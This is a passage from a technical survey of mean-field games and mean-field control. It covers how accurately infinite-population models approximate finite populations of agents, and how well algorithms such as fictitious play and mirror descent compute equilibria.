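The finite game is nevertheless easy to play well. Yardim and colleagues remark that a different policy, which doesn't change over time, has an exploitability per step of at most order (log N)/H. Their proof indicates that this policy is to always choose A. Once all agents are on one side, none can improve on it. The policy is also nearly an equilibrium of the infinite game, and it falls short of an exact one only because a small extra term makes B better. The mean-field model omits the herding that makes the policy good in the finite game. A modeller who finds several near-equilibria of a limit model therefore has a reason to try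 all of them in a finite simulation.

For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues change the ramp so that a majority on one side sends agents to the other side. The even split is then the only stationary distribution, and a finite population ends up moving back and forth in one crowd. In their proof, deviations at least double every round. A deviation of order 1/√N thus becomes large after about log₂√N rounds, or log₂N steps. Rewards from that point on have a discount weight of

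γ^(log₂N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)),

and the exploitability is at least of this order. For γ above 1/√2, or about 0.71, this shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. At γ = 0.9 the exponent is only 0.152, so halving the error takes about 96 times as many agents, compared with four times at the usual rate. At γ = 0.99 it takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many.

The proof of this result makes one reward coefficient exponentially small in N, so the game changes slightly as the population grows. The result rules out a better guarantee that holds for all Lipschitz games at a given N, but it does not establish that the error in any single fixed game shrinks this slowly.

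### When the errors stay small

The counterexample requires transitions that depend on the population. If they don't, as many finite-horizon papers assume, L_P is 0 and L is at most 1, and Yardim and colleagues point out that their lower bound no longer applies.

When agents ignore each other's positions as they move, a direct argument gives a much smaller bound than the general theorem. The agents stay independent, so the distance dₜ is at most σ at every step, and the deviator's path is exactly as in the limit model. The only remaining error comes from the population's effect on rewards, so the gain is at most about 2L_R Hσ, which is linear in H instead of cubic. For 20 steps, two states and L_R = 1/2, slightly more than 100 agents are enough to keep the gain below 2, compared with 105,000 in the table of upper bounds for L = 1.

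Guo and Laurière use the same independence in their proof for continuous rewards. Their theorem gives no convergence rate, but a Lipschitz constant for the rewards supplies one. The argument covers crowds in which people dislike density but can still walk through it, though not epidemics or traffic in which congestion delays drivers.

A short horizon also reduces the number of agents needed, even if L is large. With L = 1.5 and the same constants as before, about 11,000 agents are enough to keep the gain over five steps below 0.5, again a tenth of the maximum. Over 20 steps, the corresponding number was 390 million.

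The remaining option is for Γ to be a contraction, which keeps the distance below σ/(1 − L) however long the game lasts. In few models is Γ a contraction everywhere, but this may not be necessary. As long as deviations are small, their growth depends on the slope of Γ along the predicted path, so its maximum slope overall may not matter.

In the epidemic with infection strength 0.8 and recovery probability 0.3, the largest slope is 1.5 if distancing is so costly that everyone socialises. If 10 per cent are infected at first, the slope along the path is 1.34, 1.27, 1.19 and 1.08 in the first four steps, then falls below 1. An initial error therefore grows to about 2.2 times its size before it shrinks. With these slopes in place of L, the bound on dₜ peaks at about 8σ after five steps, whereas with L = 1.5 throughout it would exceed 6,600σ after 20 steps.

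In the six-state game, by contrast, the predicted path stays exactly at the even split, where the deviation grows eightfold every round. A modeller can check for such growth by computing the slopes along the predicted path, or matrices of partial derivatives if there are more than two states, and seeing whether their products grow. This is easier than finding a worst-case bound, but it is valid only while deviations are small, so it cannot replace a proof. It would still have immediately revealed this growth in the counterexample.

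### Guarantees for every agent

Yardim and colleagues bound an agent's gain averaged over its possible starting states. If 1 per cent of agents start in some state and each gain 1, the average gain can still be only 0.01.

In a finite model, a small change to the derivation removes this problem. The comparison made along the deviator's path also works for an agent who keeps π̂, from any given starting state. Using it for both agents gives a bound of the same order from every state in which agents may start.

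A deviator might also know more than its own state. Saldi and colleagues, like Guo and Laurière, exclude such deviators, arguing that agents in practice have limited memory and computing power. But a trader might watch the whole market, so someone judging a policy's stability may want to include them.

This knowledge helps the deviator little if the population stays near its predicted path. Observing others is useless in the limit model, so in the finite game it can help only to the extent that μ̂ₜ differs from μₜ. At step t, the deviator can gain at most L_R dₜ immediately from this difference, and at most L_P dₜ/2 for each remaining step. Summing these bounds over the game gives the same two sums as before. *Risk-averse mean field games* (Cheng and Jaimungal, 2023) uses this stricter definition of exploitability, in which the deviator observes everyone's state. It also shows that, under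 suitable conditions, restricting the deviator to policies that respond continuously to the population makes a negligible difference.

The error is harder to bound when states are unbounded, because a single extreme agent can move the mean field. Suppose a price depends on the average savings of 10,000 households. A household with $10 billion raises the average by $1 million, so it can't treat the price as given. The expected gain from deviating from the mean-field strategy, averaged over all households, may still be small if such fortunes are rare enough.

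Djete and Touzi bound the gain uniformly, for all agents at once and for every initial state. Their result depends on which Lipschitz condition the model satisfies:

- Under the usual condition, with a Wasserstein distance of order p (which averages the p-th power of the distance travelled), the uniform guarantee covers agents whose initial state has a size of at most N^δ, for any δ below 1/p. This range grows with N and eventually includes almost everyone.
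- Under a stronger condition, the guarantee covers all agents. The distance between distributions now counts any movement of more than 1 as 1, so a single agent can change the empirical distribution by at most 1/N, however extreme its state.

The price in the example satisfies the usual condition for p = 1 if it varies smoothly with average savings. It violates the stronger condition because one rich household can change the average by any amount. If each household's savings were capped at $1 million before averaging, the price would satisfy both conditions.

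Djete and Touzi prove these results for a one-period model and for a continuous-time model with noise that agents cannot control. In the one-period model, each agent's outcome depends on everyone else's outcome in the same period, so they must also assume a Lipschitz constant below 1 to make the outcomes well defined. Their theorems show that the largest gain goes to zero but give no rate, so a modeller cannot use them to check whether 10,000 households are enough. As they acknowledge, the distinction between averaged and uniform guarantees disappears when the state space is bounded. Their work therefore matters mainly for models of wealth, prices or other quantities with long tails.

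### Whether finite equilibria approach mean-field equilibria

The results so far concern using an equilibrium of the limit model in a finite game. The converse question is whether equilibria of finite games approach a mean-field equilibrium as the number of agents grows. Guo and Laurière distinguish the two directions and focus on the first, because it justifies solving the limit model in practice and doesn't require an exact equilibrium in the finite game.

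The converse can fail. Guo and Laurière cite counterexamples by Doncel and colleagues from 2019 and, in continuous time, by Cardaliaguet and Rainer from 2020. Threats are one simple way it can fail. Suppose each of N agents chooses at every step whether to contribute to a common fund. Everyone receives twice the fraction of agents who contribute, and contributing costs 1. All agents see the fraction who contributed at the previous step.

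One possible policy is to contribute if everybody contributed in the previous step, and otherwise not to contribute. If all agents follow it, each earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9. An agent who stops contributing earns just under 2 in that step. After that nobody contributes, and the agent can earn at most 0 per step. The policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every N ≥ 3.

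In the infinite population, one agent who stops contributing does not change the fraction who contribute, so nobody notices or punishes it, and the agent gains 1 at every step. The only mean-field equilibrium is that nobody contributes and everyone receives 0. The finite-population equilibria always give each agent 10, so neither the behaviour nor the reward approaches that of the mean-field equilibrium as the population grows.

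These threats require a policy that reacts sharply to a change of 1/N in the population. Cheng and Jaimungal exclude such policies by requiring agents to respond continuously to the population, with the same limit on how sharply they respond for every N. They then prove a form of the converse. If N is large and the agents' average exploitability is small, the finite population behaves much like some approximate mean-field equilibrium whose exploitability is at most the agents' average plus a small error. The result allows agents to use different policies and the limit model to have several equilibria.

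The analysis uses approximate equilibria throughout because real populations rarely reach an exact equilibrium, and an approximate equilibrium may not be close to any exact one. An example also shows that, without the continuity condition, the result needs another assumption.

Cheng and Jaimungal also review earlier results in continuous time. Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions proved that when the limit equilibrium is unique, equilibria among agents who observe each other converge to it. Daniel Lacker showed in 2020 that without uniqueness, such equilibria converge to weak mean-field equilibria, in which the path of the population may be random. A modeller who looks only for equilibria with a predictable path may therefore miss some behaviour of large populations.

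The direction that matters depends on how the model is used. A company that programs delivery drones for independent owners wants to know whether any owner would gain by changing the program, and the first direction is enough for that. A regulator who wants to predict prices in a market with 50 sellers also needs the converse, because 50 sellers can watch each other closely enough to keep prices high by threats, and a mean-field model would not include that equilibrium. With 50,000 sellers the threat is less plausible, because each seller would have to detect and react to a change of 0.002 per cent in the market's behaviour.

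## Bounding the error when agents cooperate

When all agents follow one plan, nobody deviates, so the quantity to bound is instead the average reward that N agents lose by using the best policy for an infinite population (the mean-field policy) rather than the best policy for N agents. If the mean-field model predicts the average reward of every policy under consideration to within e, this loss is at most 2e, because the mean-field policy's reward may be up to e lower than predicted and the best N-agent policy's reward up to e higher.

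This error is easier to bound than the error in a game, because the proof does not have to track an agent who deviates. With L = 1, the bound grows like H² instead of H³. In the earlier example with 20 steps, two states and L_R = 1/2, about 44,000 agents are enough to keep the planner's loss below 2, while the bound for a game required 105,000.

That calculation assumes agents do not observe the distribution. If they do, as in the planner's Bellman equation, the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π also affects how fast errors grow.

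### The growth factor

In *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, Gu, Guo, Wei and Xu prove an error of order 1/√N for discounted control. It holds for all policies with a given L_π and from any starting configuration. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the same rate with smaller constants. For identical agents with S states and A actions, their error is of order

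(√S + √A)/√N.

The √S comes from randomness in the agents' next states and the √A from randomness in their actions. The √A appears because both papers let agents affect one another through the fraction taking each action, as well as the fraction in each state. Their L_P multiplies the sum of the two distances.

The growth factor extends the earlier bound 1 + L_P + L_π. In two populations a distance d apart, the action fractions differ by at most (1 + L_π)d, so the transition probabilities now differ by at most L_P(d + (1 + L_π)d) instead of L_P d. The gap therefore grows at each step by a factor of at most

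G = 1 + L_π + L_P(2 + L_π).

Mondal and colleagues write S_P for this factor. As in stationary games, discounting has to outweigh this growth, so their bound requires γG < 1. Gu and colleagues require the slightly stricter condition γ(1 + 2L_P)(1 + L_π) < 1.

Anyone citing the Gu result should use the published version. Mondal and colleagues report that an earlier version contained an incorrect result, which its authors corrected after Mondal's group described the error.

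### How restrictive the condition is

With L_P = L_π = 0.1, G is 1.31 and γ must be below 0.763, so a reward five steps ahead counts for at most about a quarter of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 and L_π = 0, L_P must be below about 0.005. If a tenth of all agents then changed both state and action, the next-state probabilities of any other agent would shift by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

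The condition is milder when agents affect each other only through their states. In this case, 1 + L_P + L_π replaces G, and the √A disappears from the error (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2023, *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The two limits become 0.83 for γ and about 0.01 for L_P.

The number of agents required rises steeply as γG approaches 1. The table applies the full 2022 bound to a model with ten states, four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and L_R = L_P = L_π = 0.1. It shows how many agents are enough to keep the error in a policy's predicted reward below a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

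| γ | Agents |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 million |
| 0.76 | 600 million |

Part of the problem is that the proof assumes that the existing gap persists in full and that every reaction to the population widens it, so G is never below 1. But a planner may make agents react to the population in order to correct fluctuations.

Suppose agents choose between two places at each step and the planner wants an even split. If one place has a fraction x > 1/2 of the agents, each agent there moves with probability (x − 1/2)/x, and everyone else stays. The infinite population is evenly split after one step from any start, so the true growth factor is 0. But this policy has L_π = 2, so G = 3 and the theorem applies only for γ < 1/3. The policy also works well in a finite population. If 10,000 agents all start at the first place, one place has about 40 agents too many after the first step and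 about 5 too many after the second. The split soon becomes exactly even, and then nobody moves again.

The experiment in Gu and colleagues' paper also violates their condition. Many senders share a network link with a capacity of 0.4 packets per sender, and packets are lost when the average sending rate exceeds this. Just above capacity, the loss probability rises by 2.5 for each unit of the average rate, so L_P is at least 1.25. With the paper's γ of 0.5, the left-hand side of the condition is at least 1.75, even if L_π = 0. Yet the mean-field policy outperformed three other methods for populations above 40.

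In other models the condition reflects a real difficulty. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, give an example with two states and no decisions. If a fraction a of the population is in state 0, each agent will be in state 0 at the next step with probability a². The cost per step is a. A small fraction in state 1 therefore roughly doubles at each step. For γ of at least 1/2, this makes the total cost infinitely steep at a = 1.

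They use the example to show that the value function need not be Lipschitz, but it also has consequences for finite populations. Suppose exactly one of N agents starts in state 1. The infinite model predicts that everyone eventually ends up there. In the finite population, state 1 empties by chance with a probability of about 20 per cent, and everyone then stays in state 0 forever. For γ = 0.9 the total cost is at most 10, and the mean-field model underestimates its expected value by the following amounts:

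| Agents | Error in total cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 0.27 |
| 100 million | 0.14 |

The error shrinks like N^(−0.15), the same exponent as in the stationary game of the previous section, so no proof could establish a rate of 1/√N. For γ below 0.71, the error from this starting point shrinks faster than 1/√N, including for γ between 0.5 and 0.71, where the value function is still not Lipschitz.

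The epidemic model has the same weakness near zero infections. With w = 0.8 and p = 0.2, an infection that starts from a single case in a large population dies out by chance about 18 per cent of the time if everyone socialises, but the mean-field model always predicts an outbreak. Planners have to account for this when preparing for the first few cases, though they can largely ignore it once an epidemic is established.

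### What the guarantee is relative to

These theorems compare the mean-field policy only with other policies that have the same limit on L_π. The best policy may not be among them. The epidemic plan described earlier, in which susceptible people abruptly go from never socialising to doing so 26 per cent of the time, has no finite L_π.

The planner could replace the switch with a gradual change over one percentage point of infections, which gives L_π = 26. With L_P = 0.8, even the milder condition then requires γ below 0.036. Allowing steeper policies therefore improves the benchmark but makes the bound useless.

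Gu and colleagues assume that the finite and infinite problems each have an optimal policy that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which lets them compare the two optimal values. Mondal and colleagues argue that the condition holds in practice because planners usually represent policies by neural networks with bounded weights. Bounded weights make L_π finite but not necessarily small. The two network layers considered earlier contributed a factor of about 41 to the upper bound, and with L_π = 41, γ would have to be below 0.024 even if L_P were 0.

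The comparison also leaves out plans that give different agents different policies, which can have a lower cost. In a two-agent example from Bayraktar and Kara, both agents start at the same place, and the team incurs a cost of 1/2 at each step they are together. The best plan sends one named agent to the other place. If both must follow the same policy, the best they can do is toss coins until they separate. With γ = 0.9, this raises the expected total cost from 0.50 to 0.91.

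The disadvantage shrinks as the population grows. If all N agents toss coins, the fraction at each place differs from 1/2 by about 0.4/√N on average. Assigning places by name would remove this error, so the loss from coin tossing really is of order 1/√N.

### Bounds that allow abrupt policies

The mean-field policy can be nearly optimal without being Lipschitz. Bayraktar and Kara state a convergence theorem that requires only Lipschitz costs and transitions. As N grows, the cost of using the mean-field policy approaches the infinite population's optimal cost. The lowest cost that N agents could achieve if they shared all their information and followed different policies approaches the same limit. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

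A rate follows if the value function V, the best total reward from each distribution, is Lipschitz. To compare V at two distributions, let the planner give both populations the same sequence of rules, chosen to be optimal for one of them. Their reactions then do not differ, so L_π plays no part. The gap grows by at most L = L_P + θ per step, where θ is the Dobrushin coefficient introduced earlier. For rewards between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant of V is therefore at most

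K_V = (L_R + 1/2)/(1 − γL), provided that γL < 1.

This is Bayraktar and Kara's condition in the notation used here. It is weaker than γG < 1 because it omits L_π and replaces the 1 in G with θ, which is at most 1.

At each step, the finite population lands on average within σ = √((S − 1)/N) of the distribution that the model predicts from its current one. This changes the value of the future by at most K_V σ. Adding up the discounted differences gives

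loss ≤ 2γK_V σ/(1 − γ).

The factor of 2 covers both the shortfall of the mean-field policy and the possible advantage of the best team policy, even one that treats agents differently. The argument assumes that agents affect each other only through their states. It doesn't require comparing a policy's behavior at two nearby distributions, so it also works for policies that change abruptly as the distribution changes.

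With two states, L_R = 1/2, γ = 0.9 and L = 1, about 32,000 agents are enough to keep the loss below 1, a tenth of the largest possible total discounted reward. If L is 0.5 instead, about 1,100 agents are enough.

Agents can also ignore fluctuations and act on the distribution the model predicts for each time, as in the local policies described earlier. An abrupt switch then happens at a fixed time, so the bound again does not include L_π. The same bound applies, at least when every starting state is known.

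This method depends heavily on an accurate model, since agents never see that the population has left its predicted path. Bayraktar and Kara bound the loss in an infinite population when the costs and transition probabilities in the planner's model may be wrong by up to λ. Surprisingly, their bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) for agents who observe the distribution than for agents who rely on the prediction. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.9, L = 1 and costs of at most 1 with a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the bound is 29 for agents who observe and 2.9 for those who rely on the prediction, although the total cost cannot exceed 10. The difference is not a reason to stop observing the population, because it probably comes from the proof, which adds up a new value error at every step for observing agents.

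### Observing a sample of the agents

A planner with 10,000 robots may be able to check only a few of them at each step. If the planner samples k agents at random, the estimated distribution has an average ℓ1 error of at most about σₖ = √((S − 1)/k). If all agents act on this estimate, the error changes their action probabilities by at most L_π σₖ, and so adds at most that much to the next distribution. The population's own sampling noise is σ, so the two are equal when

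k = L_π² N.

With L_π = 0.1, a sample of 100 robots thus adds no more error per step than the randomness of the 10,000 robots does. If L_π were 1, the planner would have to observe all 10,000 to get the same guarantee.

The value function again gives a bound without L_π. A planner who chooses the best rule for the estimated distribution loses at most 2K_V σₖ at that step. This holds even near an abrupt switch in the optimal rule, because the rules that are optimal on either side of the switch are almost equally good there. The total loss from sampling is at most 2K_V σₖ/(1 − γ). In the two-state example with L = 0.5, a sample of about 1,300 agents keeps this loss below a tenth of the largest possible reward, regardless of population size.

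This argument requires all agents to use the same estimate. If each agent takes its own sample near an abrupt switch, some will follow one rule and some the other, and the mixture may be much worse than either. Bayraktar and Kara describe a population in which this happens. The agents choose between two places, and the cost is zero if they split evenly or if everyone is at the first place. Tossing coins and sending everyone to the first place are therefore both optimal. If each agent picks one of these plans at random, three quarters of them end up at the first place, at a cost of 1/4 per step. For γ = 0.9 the total is 2.25. (The paper prints the total as β/(1 − 4β), where β is the discount factor, but the sum is β/(4(1 − β)).)

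When policies are smooth, separate samples can work better than a shared one because the agents' individual errors partly cancel across the population. An error in a shared estimate moves every agent in the same direction. A planner should therefore broadcast one estimate if its policy has sharp thresholds, but agents with gradual policies can rely on their own estimates.

### Shared states and several classes

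The bounds also hold under some shared shocks. In Mondal and colleagues' 2023 model, all agents observe a global state, such as passenger demand in a city, which affects everyone and depends on the population. Agents still move independently given the global state and everyone's current states and actions. The error remains of order (√S + √A)/√N, regardless of the number of global states, and the bound still requires γG < 1.

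If agents see only noisy signals of the shared state, Bayraktar and Kara's 2026 result, described earlier, still gives an error bound of order 1/√N, even for policies that react abruptly to a signal.

With several classes of agents, the error depends on how the classes affect one another. Suppose a city has 9,900 taxis and 100 ambulances. Mondal and colleagues consider two cases:

- If ambulances matter in proportion to their share of all vehicles, the error is proportional to (√9,900 + √100)/10,000, or about 0.011.
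- If vehicles respond to the distribution of ambulances among themselves, the error is proportional to 1/√9,900 + 1/√100, or about 0.11.

In the second case, a fluctuation among only 100 ambulances has its full effect on everyone. The growth factor also rises with the number of classes. With L_P = L_π = 0.1, γ must be below 0.61 for two classes and below 0.2 for ten. A separate result in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) allows non-uniform interaction if rewards are affine in the distribution that each agent sees.

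### Smaller errors and learned policies

The error can be much smaller than 1/√N when costs are smooth. In the population of coin tossers, the distance of the fraction x from 1/2 averages about 0.4/√N, while the squared distance averages only 1/(4N). With 10,000 agents, these averages are 0.004 and 0.000025. Under a smooth cost, positive and negative fluctuations cancel to first order and only their variance remains, whereas a cost with a sharp corner at the target rises in both directions, so the fluctuations don't cancel.

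Carmona and Laurière prove that the error is of order 1/N for a model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their one-dimensional test case, the best coefficients for a linear policy are the same for every population of at least two agents, so the mean-field policy is the best linear policy even for two agents. The policies they trained on simulated populations had an average cost within 0.13 per cent of the best linear policy's for two agents and within 0.06 per cent for 100.

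Such results are harder to obtain outside this model, because a learned policy has several sources of error. Gu and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues both combine the error from a finite population with the error of a learning algorithm. In Mondal and colleagues' paper, learning a policy to within an error e takes on the order of 1/e³ samples. Halving the total error therefore takes about four times as many agents and eight times as many samples. Both guarantees rely on Lipschitz policies and a small enough γ.

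Carmona and Laurière call for research that bounds the gap between a learned mean-field policy and the true optimum of the finite problem, in models beyond those already covered. Such a bound would have to include the errors from the finite population, limited data, the approximate representation of policies or values, and incomplete optimisation. The policy would also have to use only information that the agents have, and run within their limits on computing time, memory and energy. Carmona and Laurière's theorem for the linear model compares the learned policy only with the optimal mean-field policy run on the same N agents, not with every policy those agents could use.

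## Computing an equilibrium from a known model

The bounds for competing agents assume the modeller already has an equilibrium policy for the infinite population, or at least one from which agents would gain little by deviating. Finding such a policy is hard because the optimality and consistency conditions must hold at the same time. Mean-field control avoids this difficulty because it is a single Markov decision process.

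### Repeated best response

The simplest algorithm in Guo and Laurière's book starts from a guessed flow, computes a best response to it, computes the flow that this response produces, and repeats. If the flow stops changing, it is an equilibrium.

The work per round does not depend on the number of agents. On a small road network scaled to 50 drivers, Guo and Laurière ran twenty rounds of a mean-field algorithm in 0.076 seconds. Twenty rounds of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for finite games, took about 120 seconds on the 50-driver game itself. (They fixed the number of rounds, not the accuracy of the result.)

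However, the loop often fails to converge, even in very simple games. Suppose a large population chooses once between two beaches, and a share p chooses the first. A visitor to the first beach gets a reward of 0.5 − p, and a visitor to the second gets −(1 − p). Crowding lowers the reward at the same rate at both beaches, but the first beach is nicer by 0.5. The rewards are equal at p = 0.75, which is the only equilibrium.

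If p is below 0.75, the best response is to go to the first beach, so the next flow has p = 1. The second beach is then better, so p drops to 0, and the loop alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Starting at exactly 0.75 doesn't prevent this, because a rule that splits ties evenly sends only half of the population to the first beach.

Although the rewards in this game are linear in p, with L_R = 1/2, and there are no transitions, the best response jumps where the two actions tie. At p = 0.7499 everyone should choose the first beach, and at p = 0.7501 everyone should choose the second. The two beaches' rewards differ by only 0.0002 at either point, so each agent is almost indifferent, yet the loop moves the whole population.

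Cui and Koeppl prove that such jumps are unavoidable in finite games. Suppose the algorithm always picks its best response from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies or those that split ties evenly. Then the map from one flow to the next is either constant or has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it can be a contraction only if it is constant. Finitely many policies can produce only finitely many flows, so as the input moves along a straight line between any two flows, the output must either stay the same or jump.

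The loop can converge even when it is not a contraction. In the meeting-place game, where agents want to be with the majority, it reaches an equilibrium in one round from any uneven start. More generally, if agents strictly prefer their equilibrium actions, a small change in the flow leaves the best response unchanged, so the loop reaches the equilibrium from any nearby start. A loop that outputs only deterministic policies cannot find an equilibrium in which agents have to randomise, as in the beach example or the stationary epidemic, where susceptible people socialise 30 per cent of the time.

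### Entropy regularisation and its bias

In *Learning Mean-Field Games*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that combining this loop with Q-learning gives unstable algorithms. They replaced the best response with a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and τ > 0 is the temperature. Agents choose almost at random when the temperature is high and almost always choose the best action when it is low. Later work, including most of the papers discussed below, either adopts the softmax or tries to avoid its side effects.

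The softmax is itself an exact best response in a slightly different game, in which agents also receive a bonus of τ times the entropy of their action probabilities. Entropy is zero for a certain choice and largest for a uniform one. At the beaches, the loop becomes

p ← σ((1.5 − 2p)/τ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function and 1.5 − 2p is the advantage of the first beach. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the slope of this map is at most 0.5/τ in size. The map is therefore a contraction for τ above 0.5. In fact, the loop converges for any τ above about 0.47.

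Iterating the contraction converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which differs from that of the original game. The last column of the table shows how much an agent could gain by switching to the better beach.

| τ | Behaviour of the loop | Regularised equilibrium p | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converges | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | Converges | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | Alternates between 0.18 and 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
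| 0.1 | Alternates between 0.01 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | Alternates between 0 and 1 | 0.745 | 0.003 |

The temperatures that give an accurate answer are thus the ones at which the loop fails to find it.

The bias is bounded in any game. With k actions, entropy lies between 0 and log k, and the regularised policy maximises reward plus τ times entropy, so no other policy can earn over τ log k more reward per step. For the beaches at τ = 0.6, this bound is 0.42, about four times the actual gain.

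The bias can easily exceed the error from having finitely many agents. If 100 agents use the exact mean-field policy at the beaches, one of them can gain only about 0.001 by deviating. At τ = 0.6, the gain is about 85 times larger. If people do choose this randomly, however, the regularised game is the better model, and τ should be estimated from their behaviour.

#### How high the temperature must be

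General theorems usually require far more regularisation than a game needs. The contraction theorem in Guo and Laurière's book applies to any unique, Lipschitz response, including the softmax. Suppose the population chooses between the beaches on eleven consecutive days. Each agent's state is the beach it visited the day before, so the game has two states, two actions and T = 10. For a game of this size, as noted earlier, the theorem requires the response's Lipschitz constant to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

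The softmax response has a Lipschitz constant of 1/τ in the distance that the theorem uses, so τ would have to exceed 1.4 million for the theorem to guarantee a contraction. At that temperature agents choose almost uniformly at random, and each could gain 0.25 per day by switching. But yesterday's choice doesn't affect today's rewards, so the eleven days are separate copies of the one-day game, and the loop is a contraction for any τ above 0.5.

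Cui and Koeppl give a threshold for k actions:

τ > k(k − 1) K_Q K_Ψ / 2,

where K_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the action values with respect to the flow, and K_Ψ is that of the flow with respect to the policy. In their left-right game, both constants are 1. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence above τ = 1, and in their experiment the loop already converged at 0.7. In longer games the constants can be much larger. Akbaş and colleagues note that the regularisation required by the available finite-horizon condition grows with the horizon.

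In a stationary game, even an arbitrarily high temperature may not make the loop a contraction. When agents act completely at random, the loop applies the population update map Γ under a uniform policy, and this map may not be a contraction. In the epidemic with infection strength 0.8 and recovery probability 0.2, for example, a small outbreak still grows by 20 per cent per step when susceptible people socialise with probability 0.5. To rule this out, Akbaş and colleagues also require transitions to depend only weakly on the population.

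Regularisation also changes the model's predictions. In a continuous-time epidemic model, Eich and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 10 and found that more people were infected in equilibrium, because agents took protective action less reliably. Someone forecasting infections from a heavily regularised equilibrium could attribute these extra infections to the disease when the regularisation caused them.

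#### Moving the reference point

Cui and Koeppl's bonus rewards agents for staying close to a reference policy, which is uniform at first. To reduce the bias, they run the loop until it converges, make the resulting policy the new reference, and start the loop again. They call this prior descent.

In the beach example with τ = 0.6, the inner loop converges every time, and the gain from switching falls from 0.11 to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.015 over the first four rounds. The limit is the exact equilibrium, because at any other p the next round raises the probability of choosing the better beach.

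Prior descent also lowered the best average exploitability in Cui and Koeppl's epidemic model, from 0.281 with a uniform reference policy to 0.068, but only when they raised the temperature after each round. At a fixed temperature, the process had not converged after 1,000 iterations. Their convergence guarantee also weakens as the reference policy becomes more uneven, because the required temperature grows with the square of the ratio of the policy's largest probability to its smallest.

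In a taxi game with too many states to solve exactly, they found no temperature that gave both convergence and a good policy. Most states require one particular action, so random behaviour performs very poorly. The uniform policy had an exploitability of about 35.

### Smaller steps and averaging under monotonicity

At the beaches, a crowd makes a beach less attractive, so the response always pushes p back towards equilibrium. The loop fails only because it overshoots, and smaller steps can prevent that. A damped loop moves only a fraction α of the way to the new flow:

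p ← (1 − α)p + α σ((1.5 − 2p)/τ).

Guo and Laurière show that this is a contraction if α is below 2/(1 + 0.5/τ). For τ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.039. With α = 0.03 and the first beach empty at the start, the damped loop settles within 50 rounds at p = 0.745, where an agent can gain only 0.003. In the undamped loop, p alternates between 0 and 1 at the same temperature.

Damping cannot help when the response moves the population away from an equilibrium. If agents prefer the more crowded beach and the beaches are otherwise identical, an even split is an equilibrium. But at a low temperature, a small majority produces a larger one, and damping only slows the move away from the even split. The loop then ends near one of the other two equilibria, with almost everyone at the same beach.

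The Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, under which rewards fall on average where the population becomes denser, rules out such herding. It also allows either of two algorithms to remove the bias completely.

#### Fictitious play

**Fictitious play** computes an exact best response to the average of all earlier flows. If the first beach starts empty, the best responses in the first four rounds are the first beach, the second, the first and the first, so the average share on the first beach is then exactly 0.75. The average keeps moving around 0.75 by shrinking amounts. From about round 100, no agent facing the average can gain more than 0.004 by deviating.

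To see why monotonicity helps, treat the number of rounds t as continuous, and let E be the exploitability of the average flow. The average moves towards the current best response, at a speed equal to the distance between them divided by t. If rewards stayed fixed, this would reduce E at the rate E/t. But rewards also change as the average moves. Under monotonicity they fall, on balance, for the actions that are gaining mass, which are the ones the best response uses. This can only reduce E further. So

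dE/dt ≤ −E/t,

and E shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

The argument requires transitions that do not depend on the population, since otherwise the average of two possible flows may not be a possible flow. It also applies only to continuous time. Yardim and colleagues list a 1/t rate for both fictitious play and mirror descent, but both proofs are for the continuous-time versions. A computer takes discrete steps, which can overshoot, so a convergence proof for the discrete version also has to limit the step size.

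Fictitious play outputs the average, and the latest best response may never improve. In the beach example, it always sends everyone to the same beach. To recover a policy from the average flow, the modeller divides the mass of each state-action pair by the mass of the state. For example, suppose one policy brings 90 per cent of agents to a junction and sends them left, while another brings 10 per cent there and sends them right. The combined policy goes left with probability 0.9, whereas averaging the two policies directly would give 0.5.

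#### Mirror descent

**Online mirror descent** needs no best responses. In each round it calculates the value of every action when all agents follow the current policy, adds these values to a running total, and applies a softmax to the total. At the beaches, if x is the running total of the first beach's advantage, scaled by a step size η, the update is

x ← x + η(1.5 − 2p), with p = σ(x).

The total stops changing only when the advantage is zero, at exactly p = 0.75, so the softmax causes no bias. From an even split with η = 1, p goes to 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71. After ten rounds it is 0.749, and an agent can gain less than 0.001 by deviating. Prior descent makes almost the same update but uses the advantage at the new p, so it needs an inner loop to find that p.

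The step size still matters. At the beaches, mirror descent is stable near the equilibrium only for η below 16/3, and stronger congestion lowers this limit. Guo and Laurière's simulations of a crowd on a 15-by-15 grid show the same pattern. The agents move towards the bottom of a concert room but avoid dense cells, and their movements do not depend on the crowd. All results are after 1,000 rounds:

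| Congestion penalty | Random movement | Method | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.0077 |
| 1 | Half of the time | Mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| 10 | None | Fictitious play with a softmax | 0.53 |
| 10 | None | Mirror descent, step 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 10 | Half of the time | Fictitious play | 0.17 |
| 10 | Half of the time | Mirror descent, step 0.01 | 0.48 |

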